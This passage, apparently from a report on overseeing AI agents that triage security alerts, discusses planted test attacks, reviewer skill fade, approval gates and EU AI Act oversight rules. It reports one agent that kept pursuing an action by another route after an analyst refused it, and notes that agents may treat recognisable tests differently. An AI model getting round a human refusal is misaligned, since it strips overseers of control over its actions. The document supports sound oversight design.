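The result applies only to attacks like the planted ones. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent missed 14 of 475 real attacks, or 2.9%. It detected 99.3% of attacks in the password-guessing category but 94% in the misconfigured-systems category, so a test set of mostly password guessing would have overstated its overall detection rate. A SOC that wants the 5% limit to hold for each kind of attack needs 59 tests of each kind.

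The tests also have to be separate attacks, because an agent that misunderstands one attack may well close all the alerts from that attack. Kersten and colleagues' ten attacks, for example, produced 22 alerts. If 59 alerts came from only ten attacks, the SOC would have closer to ten tests than 59, and ten passes show only that the miss rate is below about 26%.

Planted attacks should use ordinary account names and realistic times, since an agent or analyst who spots a test may treat it with unusual care. Someone outside the shift should keep a list of the planted attacks, so that the SOC can call off the response before it disrupts real work. Even careful tests copy known attacks, so random review is still useful for finding kinds that nobody thought to plant.

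The SOC could also test its human approvers by placing a harmful request in the approval queue once a week, with the tool set to block it even if the analyst approves. After a few months, the SOC would know how many of these requests its analysts catch and whether they catch fewer at the end of a shift.

### Practice for people who handle only exceptions

Reviewers can catch mistakes only if they know the work, and automation reduces their practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so experienced operators who have spent years watching may perform like beginners when they have to take over. The cases that reach them are also harder than average. She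 added that people can't watch closely for long when almost nothing happens, and that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills from manual work that later operators won't have.

Bainbridge's argument applies well to triage. Kersten and colleagues' analysts used what they had learned from earlier alerts in routine work to recognise common false alarms and addresses they had seen attack before. The university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied had 10 to 20 student analysts and only two full-time ones, and it served partly as a place to learn. If agents close the routine alerts, future reviewers may never see enough normal activity to recognise abnormal activity. This risk is inferred from Bainbridge's argument rather than from a measured loss of skill in SOCs.

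Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. A SOC could give each analyst a few complete investigations a week with the agent's verdict hidden. If these come from the random sample and the planted attacks, analysts can maintain their skills and measure the agent's performance in the same hours.

### Oversight that can change the outcome

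An analyst needs enough time to check each request. If she receives 200 requests in an eight-hour shift, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, even if she does nothing else. A SOC that can't add staff has to reduce the number of requests or admit that they aren't being properly checked.

The analyst also needs independent evidence, such as the account directory or a network sensor, and her refusal has to stop the action. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from a gate that controls whether the action runs. A SOC can test which it has by refusing a harmless request and checking whether the change still happens by any route. The analyst must also be able to stop the agent altogether,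 without waiting for a manager or fearing blame for a false alarm.

Finally, the SOC needs to measure how many known errors its reviewers catch. Without that number, it can't tell whether reviewers approve carefully or out of habit, or whether a new approval screen has helped.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act sets no minimum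 share of errors that overseers must catch.

Most SOC agents probably fall outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but its introductory text (recital 55) excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An agent that also repairs ordinary faults in a power company's control systems might therefore not qualify. An agent that monitors employees for signs of misconduct could also count as high-risk under the list's employment heading. A SOC in either position needs legal advice, and others can use Article 14 as a voluntary checklist.

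Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) asks organisations to decide in advance which steps need human approval, such as irreversible actions. It also warns that people tend to trust a system too much after it has worked reliably, and recommends regular audits of whether the oversight still works. Auditors could measure what share of planted requests and attacks the reviewers catch.
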